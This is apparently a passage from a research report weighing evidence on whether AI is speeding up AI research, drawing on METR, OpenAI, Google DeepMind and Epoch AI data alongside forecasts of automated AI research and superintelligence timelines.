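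A model with a 27-hour time horizon can't necessarily replace a person for 27 hours on every job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that success rates fall substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. Kinniment and colleagues also tried tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on these. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. These results fit the pattern in evolutionary search, which works best when a program can score each attempt quickly and reliably.

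OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, gives the company's record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

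The sevenfold faster fall in loss is surprising because loss normally falls more slowly as models get better. For example, if every tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the loss that a model could still avoid, that avoidable loss falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, then about 0.51, so each increase removes less than the one before. Steady growth in computation should have produced a slowdown. Something else must have changed, such as better methods or much faster growth in computation, but we can't tell from the loss figures whether AI was responsible. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, but that doesn't establish how much AI had contributed by 2026. The faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

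### Evidence against a speed-up

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability rose at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

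A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The situation may have changed, or he may have described it more generously than the data supported. Both statements could also be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to maintain a steady pace, and AI could be supplying that effort. Its contribution would then be large even though progress wasn't accelerating.

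Google DeepMind has similar resources and models to Anthropic, so an effect of AI in general ought to appear there too. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined also suggests that Anthropic may be unusual. However, the two companies used different indexes, and neither has published enough data for a proper comparison.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on work done by its own staff. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even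 though the two are about equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

These weaknesses matter for self-improvement because a researcher who settles for a first attempt loses most of the advantage of being able to run thousands, and one who prefers their own work to better work can't reliably select improvements. But an AI doesn't need to meet the standard of a good employee to speed up research. People can choose the problems and check the results, as they do now, and leave the rest to AI. Epoch AI's results are therefore stronger evidence that research isn't yet fully automated than that partial automation has little effect.

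### A smooth acceleration or a sudden jump?

The time-horizon data fit smooth progress best, since the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled at a fairly regular pace. Google DeepMind's steady index also fits smooth progress, but shows no acceleration.

Other measurements show a break in the trend. TasteVal's trend became much steeper in December 2025, around the release of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's loss started to fall faster in early 2026. Both changes were abrupt by the standards of a yearly trend, but they increased the rate of progress rather than suddenly lifting models to a far higher level.

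Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. The best explanation was the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. These brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several smoothly accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so the data are also consistent with gradual acceleration.

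METR's estimate for Anthropic is ambiguous in a similar way, because it compares one average with another. If progress jumped to 1.9 times its earlier pace in October 2025 and stayed there, the average for the following year would be 1.9. The average would be the same if the pace had climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8. In the first case the acceleration is over, while in the second, Anthropic is already moving nearly three times as fast as before and still speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026) argues for the second case in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that the results for unreleased models rule out a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model with an unchanged pace otherwise, although the public models alone could be read that way.

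At Anthropic the pace roughly doubled within about a year, which is close to what Christiano suggested for the first stage and much slower than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours. Yudkowsky's view allows for ordinary progress until AI can do all the research without people. No company has reached that point, so these measurements don't rule out a much faster change later.

### Forecasts

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and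 65%.

The forecasts of earlier dates rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If that speed-up turns out to be a one-time gain, or limited to that company, there is much less reason to expect the earlier dates. The forecasts therefore add little independent support to the measurements.

Jaffe and Sherburn show how sensitive such forecasts are to one input. They replaced the assumption in the AI Futures Project's model about how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments with their own faster estimate. The chance that this skill alone would make AI research accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. When they applied their estimate to Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop sustained itself across most of the plausible range, but only if AI ran the whole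 laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because the calculations assume that the trend will continue and that models will improve at choosing problems as fast as they have at choosing experiments.

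Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median answers were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. That is a broader milestone than automated AI research, and the institute collected the answers in April and May 2026, before METR published its findings about Anthropic.
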